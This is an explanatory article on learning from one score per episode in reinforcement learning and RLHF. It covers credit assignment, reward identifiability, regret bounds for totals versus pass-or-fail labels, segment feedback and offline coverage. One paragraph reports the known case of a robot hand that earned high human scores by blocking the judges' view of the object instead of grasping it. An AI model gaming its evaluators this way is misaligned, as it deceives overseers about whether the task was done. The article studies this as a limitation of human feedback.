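# Whole-episode feedback in reward specification and learning from human feedback

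## What a single score per episode does and does not tell a learner

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that rates what it did, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers later. Textbooks usually assume that a number arrives after every action, but in many real tasks it arrives only once, at the end, as when a game is won or lost or a customer rates a conversation after hanging up. Whole-episode feedback is any single score, label or comparison that covers a complete attempt. Researchers study how much a system can learn from so little feedback, and whether the people who give it can convey what they want.

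When a robot folds a pile of laundry, one attempt, from the first grasp to the last fold, is an episode. At each step the robot is in some state (where the clothes and the grippers are) and takes an action (pull this sleeve). The record of all the states and actions is the trajectory, though many papers use "trajectory" and "episode" interchangeably. The number of steps is the horizon, written H. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes this rule. If every step earns a number, called the reward, then the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Training aims to find the policy with the highest average return. The return is averaged because cloth slips, so the same policy will produce different episodes on different attempts.

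*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) uses folding clothes as an example. It is hard to say what reward a half-finished fold should get, but anyone can look at the pile afterwards and see whether the clothes are folded. Per-step feedback gives a separate score for each step; papers on language models tend to call it process supervision or a process reward. Whole-episode feedback, also called outcome, trajectory or aggregate feedback, may be a graded number or, as in the setting Chatterji and colleagues analysed, a pass or fail after H steps.

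A reward model is a function that developers fit to human or automatic judgements and then use to score behaviour that nobody has judged. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating *what* to achieve from *how* to achieve it. The user's judgements train the reward model, and the reward model's scores train the system, so the user need not watch every attempt. This matters when a system may take weeks of play to learn one video game.

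Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the objective from people's judgements instead of a formula written in advance. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. Chatbot developers use RLHF widely, treating a reply or a conversation as the episode.

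### Three separate questions

Does one score per episode make the intended goal harder to learn? The question runs together three difficulties that can turn up independently:

- Can anyone work out from the scores what each step was worth?
- Can the system find good behaviour with the scores, and in how many episodes?
- Does the score express what the evaluator wants?

Casper and colleagues similarly group the known problems of RLHF by whether they involve the reward model, the policy or the human feedback.

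A system can learn to get high scores without learning the intended task. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged flat pictures of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object in three dimensions. The hand learned to get high scores by moving into the judges' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because the two looked alike in the pictures. Per-step scores from the same judges looking at the same pictures would presumably have contained the same error at every step.

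A score can also express the goal exactly and still give a learner little help in reaching it. Suppose a vault has 20 two-way switches and opens for only one setting. "Open" or "shut" expresses exactly what the owner wants, but there are 2²⁰ settings, a little over a million, and until the learner opens the vault, it has only a list of settings that failed.

No amount of data removes the third question either. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that a reward function is not directly observable in any kind of data, so every method has to assume something about how people's judgements relate to what they value. The essay considers separately whether a method converges on a good reward function when its assumption holds and how badly the method goes wrong when the assumption fails.

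### A two-step example

Suppose a system performs a two-step task, choosing first a or b, then c or d. It faces the same situation at the second step whichever option it chose first. An evaluator scores only complete episodes.

| First action | then c | then d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 5 |
| b | 4 | 6 |

Suppose the evaluator's score is additive, meaning that it is the sum of one value for the first action and one for the second. Three of the totals then determine the fourth. Going from a-c to a-d changes only the second action and adds 2. Going from a-c to b-c changes only the first and adds 1. So b-d must score 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and a learner that has never tried b followed by d can already predict that it is the best episode available. The number of episodes a learner can predict without trying them grows with the horizon. With 20 two-way choices and additive, noiseless scores, 21 totals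 (one for a starting episode, and one for each episode that differs from it in a single choice) are enough to predict more than a million others.

All of this depends on the assumption that values add. If b-d had scored 10, no pair of separate values would fit the table, and the other three totals would have given a wrong prediction. Letting the state include everything that has happened so far always restores additivity, because "d after b" then has its own value, distinct from "d after a". But the number of values to learn then grows as fast as the number of possible episodes, so additivity no longer reduces how much there is to learn. The vault, where every switch must be right, is an extreme case.

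Pass-or-fail labels can break additivity in a milder way. In the model of Chatterji and colleagues, the chance of a pass is an S-shaped (logistic) function of a weighted sum of the trajectory's features. Even when those features are sums over steps, the best policy may need to depend on the whole history, not just the current state, because the same improvement changes the chance of a pass by different amounts at different points on the curve.

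Additivity lets a learner predict totals. It does not let the learner recover the step values, as these three splits show:

| Split | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 6 | 7 | −3 | −1 |

Every row reproduces all four totals. Adding any constant to both first actions and subtracting it from both second actions leaves every episode's score unchanged. The four totals don't determine the four unknowns, because the fourth total follows from the other three, which leaves one number free. This doesn't affect the choice of actions, since in every row b scores 1 more than a and d scores 2 more than c.

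Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Knowing the exact return of every possible episode leaves only one ambiguity in the rewards, apart from those of transitions that the system can never reach. Each state can be given an arbitrary number, its potential, which is zero at the start and end of the task. Each step's reward can then be raised by the potential of the state it enters and lowered by the potential of the state it leaves. These amounts cancel over any episode, so the return stays the same (their version includes a discount on later rewards, which changes the formula but not the result). The two-step example has one intermediate state, whose potential is the free constant. If a and b led to different states, each would have its own constant, and three totals would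 no longer predict the fourth.

Since the shifts don't change any return, they don't change the ranking of policies either. However, Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and an evaluator who behaves exactly as the learning method supposes, and they list both as limitations. They also warn that a reward function learned in one environment comes with no guarantees in another where the system can reach very different states. The example shows how this could go wrong if the learner gains the option to stop after the first step and collect nothing more. Under the first split it should continue, since b-d earns 6 and b alone earns 1, but under the third it should stop, since that earns 7 instead of 6. The old totals aren't enough to determine which is right, but scoring a single one-step episode would be.

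A system can also improve without any split at all. REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement-learning methods, works directly on the policy. For a language model, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes its update as

(R(x, y) − baseline) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y the complete answer, R its one score and π(y | x) the probability that the model produces y. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments of which it consists. So the method pushes every token in a good answer up by the same factor, and every token in a bad answer down.

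On the two-step task, this method can adjust a choice in the wrong direction after a single episode, but the errors cancel over many episodes. If the system chooses at random, the average total is 4.5, which can serve as the baseline. The episode a-d scores 5, so the method makes both a and d more likely, although a was the worse first choice. The episode b-c scores 4, so the method makes b less likely, although b was the better first choice. Over many episodes, those with b average 5 against 4 for those with a, and those with d average 5.5 against 3.5 for those with c, so the learner comes to prefer b and d without estimating the value of either.

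A single score per episode is a noisy measure of any one choice. When a learner compares actions a and b at the first step, the score also varies with the second choice and, in a longer task, with all the other choices. If the steps contribute independently and by similar amounts, the variance from the rest of the episode grows in proportion to the number of steps, H. The number of episodes needed to detect the effect of any one step then grows roughly in proportion to H as well.

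### Judging results and assigning credit

Such a blunt signal is worth accepting mostly because people can give it, often correctly. Leike and colleagues built their research direction on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note that a bare "yes" or "no" can be as hard to check as to produce, but that asking for an explanation usually makes checking easier than producing again. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, while judging each line of the working takes a competent reader.

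*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between judging whole episodes, which gives people more context, and judging single steps, which produces feedback that is much easier to learn from but that people often find tedious or impractical to provide. Rewarding every action by hand takes a great deal of effort, delays training while the system waits, and requires numbers that people struggle to assign consistently.

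An evaluator who gives one score per episode also does not need to know which action caused the result. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, gives the example of a robot making espresso that picks up the portafilter (the handled basket for the ground coffee) in the wrong way and then struggles to insert it. An evaluator scoring each step could easily pass the grasp and mark down the insertion, although the grasp was the mistake. An evaluator who checks only whether there is coffee in the cup cannot make that error, and the robot has to find out what went wrong. Leike and colleagues count it as an advantage of reward modelling that the system, rather than the user, traces results back to actions.

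The standard complaint against whole-episode feedback is that it leaves the learner with the problem of credit assignment. The term goes back to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that each ultimate success involves a vast number of internal decisions. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Delayed and noisy feedback makes it hard to separate a good decision from a lucky one. The survey's introductory example is a small maze in which the first move alone decides whether the agent reaches the reward. Every later move in a successful episode shares the good result but had no influence on it.

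Language models produce a very large number of candidates for credit. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) cites an average of about 23,000 tokens for one model's answers to problems from a hard mathematics competition, where each answer receives a single mark for right or wrong. Zhang considers giving every token the same credit a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories. When a long task with tools fails, one wrong call at the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang found 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 that were designed mainly to distribute credit better.

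Zhang also defines the credit of an action as the difference in expected result between taking it and taking some reference action, starting from the same situation and following the same procedure afterwards. In the two-step example, the credit of b against a is 1 in every split, so the free constant drops out. If an experimenter can restore the situation and try both actions, averaging the differences gives an unbiased estimate of credit. Old records may not be enough. For example, an agent might pick one of two tools according to a condition that the records omit, and succeed in every recorded episode. It could be that the first tool always works and the second works only in the condition in which the agent picks it, or the reverse. The records would be identical in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell even which tool is better.

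Robots that gather fresh experience are in a stronger position. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, with an outcome label for each episode. From those labels they fitted a value function, which predicts at each moment how many steps remain until success. When the prediction suddenly worsens, the system can treat the preceding action as a bad one. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the rate of completed work and roughly halved failures, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. But the robots' initial training also drew on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, and people could step in to correct mistakes during practice, so the gains don't show what the outcome labels could have done alone.

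## A small world scored once per episode: a total compared with a pass or fail

The two-step task had four numbers to learn. Most proofs about whole-episode feedback concern a somewhat larger world that is still small enough to list in full, with S states, A actions in each state, and episodes of H steps. The dynamics are the rules, possibly involving chance, for how an action leads from one state to the next. A learner may know them beforehand, as in a board game, or may have to discover them.

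Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, began the analysis of small worlds where the learner receives only the total of the step rewards. Chatterji and colleagues replaced the total with a pass or a fail. In the worst case, replacing the total with a pass or fail makes learning harder by much more than replacing step scores with a total does.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

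In the model of Efroni and colleagues, each pair of a state and an action has an average reward between 0 and 1, and this average is the same at every step. The learner observes its whole trajectory and then one number. Imagine a cleaning robot whose episodes last four steps, and which spends each step sweeping carpet, sweeping tiles or waiting. Its records might look like this:

| Episode | Carpet | Tiles | Waiting | Total |
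|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |

The only solution to these three equations in three unknowns is 0.5 for carpet, 0.8 for tiles and 0.2 for waiting. Nobody scored individual steps, but the totals were enough to find these values because the robot mixed the activities in different proportions in each episode.

Real totals contain noise, so no set of rewards will fit them all exactly. The learner therefore looks for the rewards that fit best. Write d_k for the list of visit counts in episode k and V_k for the total. The estimate is the list of rewards r that minimises

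Σ (d_k · r − V_k)² + λ‖r‖²,

where the sum runs over past episodes and λ sets a small penalty on large values. This is ordinary regularised least squares, and it has an exact solution:

r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ d_k V_k, with M = λI + Σ d_k d_kᵀ.

After each episode, the learner counts its visits. It adds the products of the counts to the matrix M and the counts times the total to a running list, then solves the equations again.

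The penalty also determines which rewards least squares returns when the data can't separate them. In the two-step task, where many splits fit the totals, least squares with a tiny λ returns 1.75 for a, 2.75 for b, 1.25 for c and 3.25 for d, because this split has the smallest sum of squared rewards among those that fit. The data support it no more than the splits in the earlier table, but it gives all four totals correctly.

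Efroni and colleagues therefore bound the error in predicted totals, using M to record which mixtures of visits the learner has tried. A robot that always splits its time equally between carpet and tiles estimates the sum of the two rewards well but their difference poorly. This becomes a problem when the robot considers a policy that sweeps only tiles.

### Choosing what to try next

A learner that gathers its own data has to choose which policy to run. Regret, the usual measure of how well it chooses, is the reward it loses over K episodes compared with running the best policy from the start. All the bounds below grow with √K or a similar power of K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. With √K, halving the average loss takes four times as many episodes.

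If the learner knows the dynamics, it can calculate d_π, a list of how many times a policy π will visit each state-action pair on average. The policy's expected return is then d_π · r, where r lists the unknown step rewards. Efroni and colleagues point out that this makes the problem a linear bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and receives a noisy payoff. In a linear bandit, each option is described by a known list of numbers, and its average payoff is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. Here the options are policies, the numbers are expected visits and the weights are step rewards.

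As in the example of 20 two-way choices, additivity leaves much less to learn. A world with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 10⁶⁰, but only 40 unknown rewards, one for each pair of state and action.

One way to choose a policy is optimism. The learner adds to each policy's estimated return a bonus proportional to √(d_πᵀ M⁻¹ d_π), which is large when the policy's mix of visits differs from the mixes already tried, and runs the policy with the highest sum. If that policy is worse than hoped, the learner still gains information. Efroni and colleagues prove that regret is then at most of order SAH√K, ignoring logarithms. However, no efficient general method is known for the type of problem that finding the highest sum poses. Their practical alternative, Thompson sampling, adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where there is less data,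 and plans as if the noisy rewards were the true ones. Standard planning methods can do this quickly, but the regret bound is larger, at (SA)^1.5 H√K.

If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, it can't compute d_π exactly, but it can count its actual visits to each pair. The least-squares estimate uses those counts, so errors in the dynamics model don't affect the reward estimates. The algorithm estimates the dynamics from the same records and adds a further bonus of about H/√n to any pair it has visited n times. The bound becomes S²A^1.5H^1.5√K, assuming SA is at least H.

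A learner can lose at most H per episode, so these bounds are informative only once they fall below HK, the most it could lose over K episodes. If we ignore constants and logarithms, in the world with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps this happens after 1,600 episodes for optimism with known dynamics, 64,000 for Thompson sampling and 6.4 million when the dynamics are unknown. These numbers reflect only what has been proven, and actual learning may well be much faster.

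The approach relies on the learner observing its trajectory. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, cite a result by Zhuo and colleagues (2026) that the regret of learners that receive the total but no record of the states and actions must grow exponentially with H in the worst case. Efroni and colleagues note that the number of episodes REINFORCE needs can also grow exponentially with H when good behaviour is hard to find by chance during exploration.

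### Replacing the total with a pass or fail

In the logistic model of Chatterji and colleagues, the learner can compute the d features of a trajectory τ, written φ(τ), but doesn't know their weights w. A trajectory with the score z = w · φ(τ) passes with probability

μ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A score of 0 means an even chance, a score of 3 a 95% chance and a score of −3 a 5% chance. The features have length at most 1 and the weights length at most B, so scores lie between −B and B.

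Their learner fits the weights by logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no data, and estimates the dynamics by counting transitions. It then runs the policy with the best optimistic chance of a pass. Over K episodes, the regret is at most of order

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^1.5)]√K,

plus a term that doesn't grow with K. Regret here counts missing passes, so one episode can cost at most 1, whereas an episode in the model with totals can cost up to H.

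If every combination of state, action and step gets its own feature, then d = SAH, which is 400 in the example world. The factor d^3.5 is then about 1.3 billion, and the bound is uninformative for roughly the first 10¹⁸ episodes. So the theorem is best read as a proof that learning from only passes and fails is possible in a number of episodes that grows as a power of d. But it also covers features that aren't sums over steps, such as whether the robot both opened the door and closed it again, provided that someone includes them.

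The constant κ measures curvature, meaning how flat the S-shaped curve gets at its ends. It is the largest value of 1/μ′(z) that the model allows, where μ′ is the slope of the curve. Chatterji and colleagues give it as at most exp(B). The exact formula is

1/μ′(z) = eᶻ + 2 + e⁻ᶻ,

so the worst case is slightly higher than exp(B), though never more than four times as high.

At z = 10, 1/μ′ is about 22,028, and an episode with that score fails about once in 22,000 attempts. If a policy change lowers the score to 9, failures become about once in 8,100 attempts, and a learner that sees only pass or fail would have to watch tens of thousands of episodes to notice. A learner that received totals with modest noise would notice the same one-point drop quickly. At z = 5, 1/μ′ is about 150. A drop from 5 to 4 changes the failure rate from one in 149 to one in 56, which takes hundreds of episodes to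 detect.

### Why the best policy may need a memory

The S-shaped curve is also the reason why, as noted earlier, the best policy may depend on the whole history. Suppose the robot arrives at its last step in the same state every time, but with a running score of −3 or +3 depending on earlier luck. A safe action leaves the score alone. A risky action adds 3 or subtracts 4 with equal probability. The chances of a pass are:

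| Score so far | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 25.0% |
| +3 | 95.3% | 63.3% |

When the episode is scored as a pass or fail, the robot should take the risky action when it is behind and play safe when it is ahead. A learner that maximised the total score would never take the risky action, because it loses half a point on average, and would need to know only the current state to choose what to do.

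Planning takes a lot of computation when a policy can depend on the whole history. By the last step of a ten-step episode in the example world, there are over 10¹⁵ possible histories, and the first algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues may have to search over policies that treat each one differently. Their efficient algorithm requires stronger assumptions. The features must be sums over the steps, which makes the running score the only information about the past that a policy has to use. The world must also be explorable. Features from different steps must not overlap, and for every direction in feature space, some policy must push the average trajectory at least a distance ω in that direction, so that the learner can test every combination of weights.

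The efficient algorithm first builds a mixture of exploratory policies, then uses it with probability 1/t^(1/3) in episode t. This exploration raises the regret from order √K to order K^(2/3). Cutting the average loss from 10% to 1% then takes about 1,000 times as many episodes, rather than 100 times as many. The bound also grows as ω shrinks, so a world with states that are almost unreachable remains hard.

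### Scoring an episode in parts

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies totals and pass-or-fail labels in a common model and varies how often the learner receives them. Each episode is divided into m equal segments, and the learner receives one total or one label per segment. Feedback covers the whole episode when m = 1 and a single step when m = H, the number of steps in an episode. Each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max, with noise of about size 1.

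For totals, the number of segments, m, hardly matters. When the learner knows the dynamics, Du and colleagues prove an upper bound of order SA√(HK), in which m appears only inside a logarithm. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than √(SAHK) in the worst case, whatever m is. Their upper bound improves on the one by Efroni and colleagues by a factor of √H, because the algorithm starts by choosing policies that measure every combination of rewards adequately. The dependence on H is therefore settled in this setting, but the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of √(SA).

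H separate scores contain more information than their sum, and they help to tell steps apart when the steps differ, but they don't improve the worst case. Suppose the robot does the same thing at all H steps. With per-step scores, it can average H readings, each with noise of size 1, and learn the reward to within about 1/√H. With a total, it has one reading of H times the reward, with noise of size √H, and dividing by H gives the same precision. The earlier estimate, that detecting the effect of a step takes about H times as many episodes, was for a choice that comes up once per episode, whereas in this model the same reward can turn up at many steps.

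Du and colleagues tested their algorithms for totals on a world with three states, five actions and 100 steps. Over 1,000 episodes, regret stayed almost the same for small m and fell slightly for large m. When the learner must also discover the dynamics, their bound is (1 + r_max)S^2.5A²H√K, again with no real dependence on m. Liu and colleagues report that Zhang and others (2025, unrelated to the survey of credit methods) have since come close to the best possible regret for whole-episode totals in listable worlds.

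With passes and fails, the upper bound contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m). The quantity H·r_max/m is the largest score that a segment can have, so this factor is another form of √κ. Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound with nearly the same exponential, which holds once K is large enough. Liu and colleagues sharpen it to

exp(H·r_max/2m) · d√(Km)

for worlds described by d features, if r_max is at least 0.5. No cleverer algorithm can remove the exponential.

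To see what splitting an episode can gain, suppose the episode has a true score of 10, spread evenly over its length, and the evaluator applies the same S-shaped curve μ to each of m equal parts. One label measures its part's score with variance 1/μ′(10/m). The sum of these variances over all m parts is roughly the number of times the learner must repeat the episode to know the full score to within about one point.

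| Parts judged separately | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22,028 |
| 2 | 301 |
| 5 | 48 |
| 10 | 51 |
| 20 | 85 |
| 100 | 401 |

Judging two halves instead of the whole cuts the number by a factor of about 73, though it takes twice as many judgements. Beyond six or seven parts the number rises again, because a very short part has a score near zero and its label is close to a coin toss. The bounds also include this effect, as the factor √m. Du and colleagues play it down, arguing that the exponential usually dominates, but this is true only while segments are long enough to have large scores.

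The experiments support the direction of the effect better than its size. Du and colleagues used nine states, five actions, 100 steps and r_max = 0.5, and over 30,000 episodes the regret fell rapidly as they increased the number of segments, m. In theory, the exponential factor rises from about 3.5 with 20 segments to about 70 billion with one. But no episode in that world can lose more than 100 points, so 30,000 episodes can't reveal a ratio that large. Liu and colleagues chose milder settings, with 24 steps and r_max = 0.1. There the exponential factor rises only from 1.05 with 24 segments to 3.3 with one, while √m falls by a factor of 4.9. The regret still fell substantially with more segments, so something besides the exponential must have contributed. Their algorithm adds more random exploration when segments are long, which may be part of the reason.

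Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut the trajectory, after seeing it and before the labels arrive. Equal lengths give the best bound. In the example above, cutting a score of 10 into 8 and 2 instead of 5 and 5 raises the number of repetitions from 301 to about 2,990, because the long part is nearly as uninformative as the whole. Equal cuts also gave the lowest regret in their experiments with four and six segments. It is still an open question whether a smarter method could benefit from cutting at meaningful points, such as the end of a manoeuvre.

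All these gains depend on the evaluator judging a half by the same standard as the whole, so that half the score produces a less lopsided verdict. It isn't clear that people do this. If they judge each half by what they expect of a half, their verdicts could be as lopsided for halves as for complete episodes, and splitting would then add little more than a second label.

The exponential factor also depends on the learner's goal. Du and colleagues want the highest total and treat passes and fails only as evidence about it. This lets them ignore policies with memory and plan efficiently, but they warn that their regret can't be compared directly with that of Chatterji and colleagues. Du and colleagues prove their lower bound using a world where every policy earns nearly the maximum reward, so almost every label is a pass when segments are long. A learner that only wanted passes would lose almost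 nothing there, however long it failed to find the best policy. The flat lower end of the curve is a bigger problem for such a learner. At a score of −10, it passes about once in 22,000 episodes and gets very little information about how to improve, even if some policy passes half the time.

### When every step has its own reward

The result that totals add no extra dependence on H assumes that a state-action pair has the same average reward at every step. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) drops this assumption. It uses costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and both the costs and the dynamics may differ from step to step. The costs may also change arbitrarily between episodes, as if an opponent had fixed them in advance. Regret compares the learner with the single best policy over all K episodes.

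For each state s, action a and step h, their algorithm estimates what they call U, the expected cost of the whole episode given that the learner is in s at step h and takes a. It doesn't try to recover the step costs, which would be pointless if they keep changing. Most reinforcement-learning methods instead use Q, the expected cost from step h onwards, but a learner that receives only totals can't separate the costs before step h from the rest. Lancewicki and Mansour show that U is enough for comparing actions. If the policy uses only the current state and step, the costs before step h can't depend on the action at step h. So U and Q differ by the same amount for every action in a given state at that step, and both give the same comparison between actions. In the two-step task, U (for rewards) is the average total from before, 3.5 for c and 5.5 for d, and the difference of 2 matches the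 difference in Q under every split.

To estimate U, the learner divides the episode's total by the probability of passing through s and a at step h if the episode did so, and uses zero otherwise. A small correction prevents extreme estimates for rarely visited pairs. After every episode, the algorithm shifts probability in each state towards the actions with lower estimated U, with a bonus for exploration.

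With known dynamics and SA at least H², the regret is of order H²√(SAK), and Lancewicki and Mansour prove that no algorithm can improve on this except by logarithmic factors. With per-step feedback, the best possible regret in the same setting is H√(SAK), so receiving only totals increases regret by a factor of H. Matching the average regret per episode of a learner with per-step feedback therefore takes about H² times as many episodes, or 100 times as many when episodes have ten steps.

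A rough calculation (not their proof) gives the same powers. Suppose that each state at each step is a separate choice between A actions, and that the learner visits the S states equally often. Each of the HS choices then comes up K/S times. If the feedback on a choice has noise of size σ, the learner loses about σ√(AK/S) on it, which adds up to σH√(SAK) over all the choices. With per-step feedback, σ is about 1. With totals, σ also includes the fluctuation in the rest of the episode. This makes σ about √H if the steps fluctuate independently, but it can be as large as H if their costs rise and fall together, which an opponent can arrange. By this estimate, independent noise would make totals worse by a factor of only √H.

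The bounds for unknown dynamics have fallen considerably, but a gap remains. Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, were the first to handle changing costs. They reduced the problem to a linear bandit with distortion, in which the option the learner plays can differ somewhat from the one it chose, for example when its model of the dynamics is slightly wrong. Cassel and colleagues (2024) studied totals in worlds with linear structure and costs whose averages stay fixed, and also derived a bound for listable worlds. Lancewicki and Mansour put the results on one scale, with each step's cost between 0 and 1 and separate dynamics for every step. This conversion multiplies the number of states in the bound of Efroni and colleagues by H.

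| Result | Feedback | Costs | Regret, unknown dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, converted | total | fixed averages | H^3.5 S² A^1.5 √K |
| Cassel and colleagues | total | fixed averages | H^3.5 S² A^1.5 √K |
| Cohen and colleagues | total | changing | H⁵ S⁶ A^2.5 √K |
| Lancewicki and Mansour | total | changing | H³ S √(AK) |
| Best known bound | per step | changing | H² S √(AK) |

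In the example world with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, Lancewicki and Mansour's bound is 160 million times smaller than Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same problem. So a large power of H or S in an upper bound is weak evidence that whole-episode feedback causes that dependence. Some of the dependence on H is unrelated to the feedback. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound of order √(SAH³K) for learners that receive a reward at every step, if the dynamics can differ between steps.

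The table again shows a factor of H between totals and per-step feedback, but here it separates two upper bounds, so better algorithms could narrow or widen the gap. The lower bound for known dynamics, H²√(SAK), also applies when the learner has to discover them, which leaves a gap of H√S between the lower and upper bounds. Learning may also be much faster when costs have fixed averages. Liu and colleagues cite algorithms by Ito and colleagues (2025) whose regret grows only logarithmically with K in that case and stays at order √K when the costs change arbitrarily. For totals, these bounds are all polynomial in S, A and H, but that guarantee depends on being able to list the states. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves an exponential gap between whole-episode and per-step feedback in some worlds with too many states to list.

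## Recorded episodes with one label each

The learners in the last section could choose what to try next. In offline reinforcement learning, a program instead learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded episodes. For example, a hospital that wants to improve a treatment has records of past patients, but it would not let a program try unusual drug sequences to fill gaps in those records. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study records with only one result per episode, such as a patient's recovery or a verdict on a proof.

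An offline learner can't run a policy to check whether it has overestimated how well that policy performs. The reliability of its estimate for a new policy depends on how closely the recorded behaviour resembles what that policy would do.

### Two measures of coverage

Suppose each recorded episode consists of 20 two-way choices, and the recorded policy made every choice by tossing a coin. The state is just the step number. The learner must predict the return of a target policy that always follows one fixed sequence of choices.

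Per-step coverage compares how often the two policies produce each pair of a state and an action. Write d_h(s, a) for the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, with π for the target policy and μ for the recorded one. The coefficient is the largest ratio:

C_step = max over h, s and a of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^μ(s, a).

At every step the target policy makes its choice with certainty and the recorded policy makes the same choice half the time, so C_step is 2. Whole-trajectory coverage compares the probabilities of complete episodes:

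C_traj = max over trajectories τ of d^π(τ) / d^μ(τ).

The coin-tossing policy produces the target sequence once in 2²⁰ episodes, so C_traj is 1,048,576. A large value of either coefficient means poor coverage. C_step can never exceed C_traj, because the probability of a pair is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that pass through it, and a ratio of two such sums can't be larger than the largest ratio between their corresponding terms.

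If the records include step rewards, the learner needs only good per-step coverage. For example, half of the records contain the target's choice at step 7, and the learner can average the rewards for that choice. If the records include only totals, the learner may need episodes that contain the target's whole sequence to predict its return, which would take about a million episodes.

### Filling in the missing rewards

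Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that per-step coverage is enough if the total is the sum of step rewards. Their method splits the records into two halves. On the first half, the learner goes through a list of N candidate reward functions and picks the one that minimises

Σ (r(τ) − Y)²,

where Y is the recorded total of episode τ and r(τ) is the sum of the candidate's step rewards over that episode. This is the least-squares idea of Efroni and colleagues, but a candidate can be any function of the state and action. The learner then uses the chosen function to fill in a reward at every step of the second half. Finally, it hands the completed records to any offline algorithm that expects step rewards.

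For n recorded episodes with returns between 0 and 1, the error in the predicted average return of a policy π is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

H^1.5 √(C_step(π) ln(N/δ) / n).

The final policy can fall short of the best one by this amount, with C_step taken for the worst-covered policy the algorithm might choose, plus the offline algorithm's own error. Jia and colleagues also note that even a learner with step rewards needs about C_step/ε² episodes in the worst case to get within ε of the best policy. So coverage affects both kinds of learner in the same way, and any remaining difference is a power of H.

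### Why the errors don't pile up

The fitted rewards reproduce the recorded totals well, but their errors at different steps might cancel in the recorded episodes and add up in the target's sequence. A short calculation rules this out in the example with 20 choices.

At each step, split the error in the fitted rewards into its average over the two actions and a deviation, which is +e_h for one action and −e_h for the other. Let m be the sum of the 20 averages. Since the recorded policy tossed a coin at every step, the deviations have independent random signs, and the mean squared error in the recorded totals is

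m² + e₁² + e₂² + … + e₂₀².

The terms in this sum cannot cancel, so a good fit requires m and every e_h to be small. The error for the target sequence is m ± e₁ ± … ± e₂₀, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most √21 times the root-mean-square error of the fitted totals on the records. If that root-mean-square error is 0.01, the error for any sequence is at most 0.046. A bound based on whole-trajectory coverage would be √(2²⁰) × 0.01, or about 10, which is useless when returns lie between 0 and 1.

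The average errors at single steps can be large even when their sum m is small. Such errors correspond to the free constant in the two-step example and are again harmless.

Jia and colleagues' main technical result, the change of trajectory measure lemma, extends this to worlds with many states and uncertain dynamics. If f(τ) is the total error over an episode, then

average of |f(τ)| under π ≤ constant × √(H³ C_step × average of f(τ)² under μ).

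The proof starts from a state that the recorded policy visits often. What happens after that state doesn't depend on how the system got there, so the errors before and after it vary independently. If either varied a lot, the total would too, and the fit would be poor. Both must therefore be nearly constant for that state, and the two constants must nearly cancel. (These constants are the potentials that Skalse and colleagues identified.) States where this fails must be rare in the records, and the target policy visits them at most C_step times as often. In an episode that avoids them, the constants cancel from one state to the next, so the total error is close to zero. The guarantee therefore depends on the mismatch between the policies at each step separately, rather than on the product of the mismatches over all the steps.

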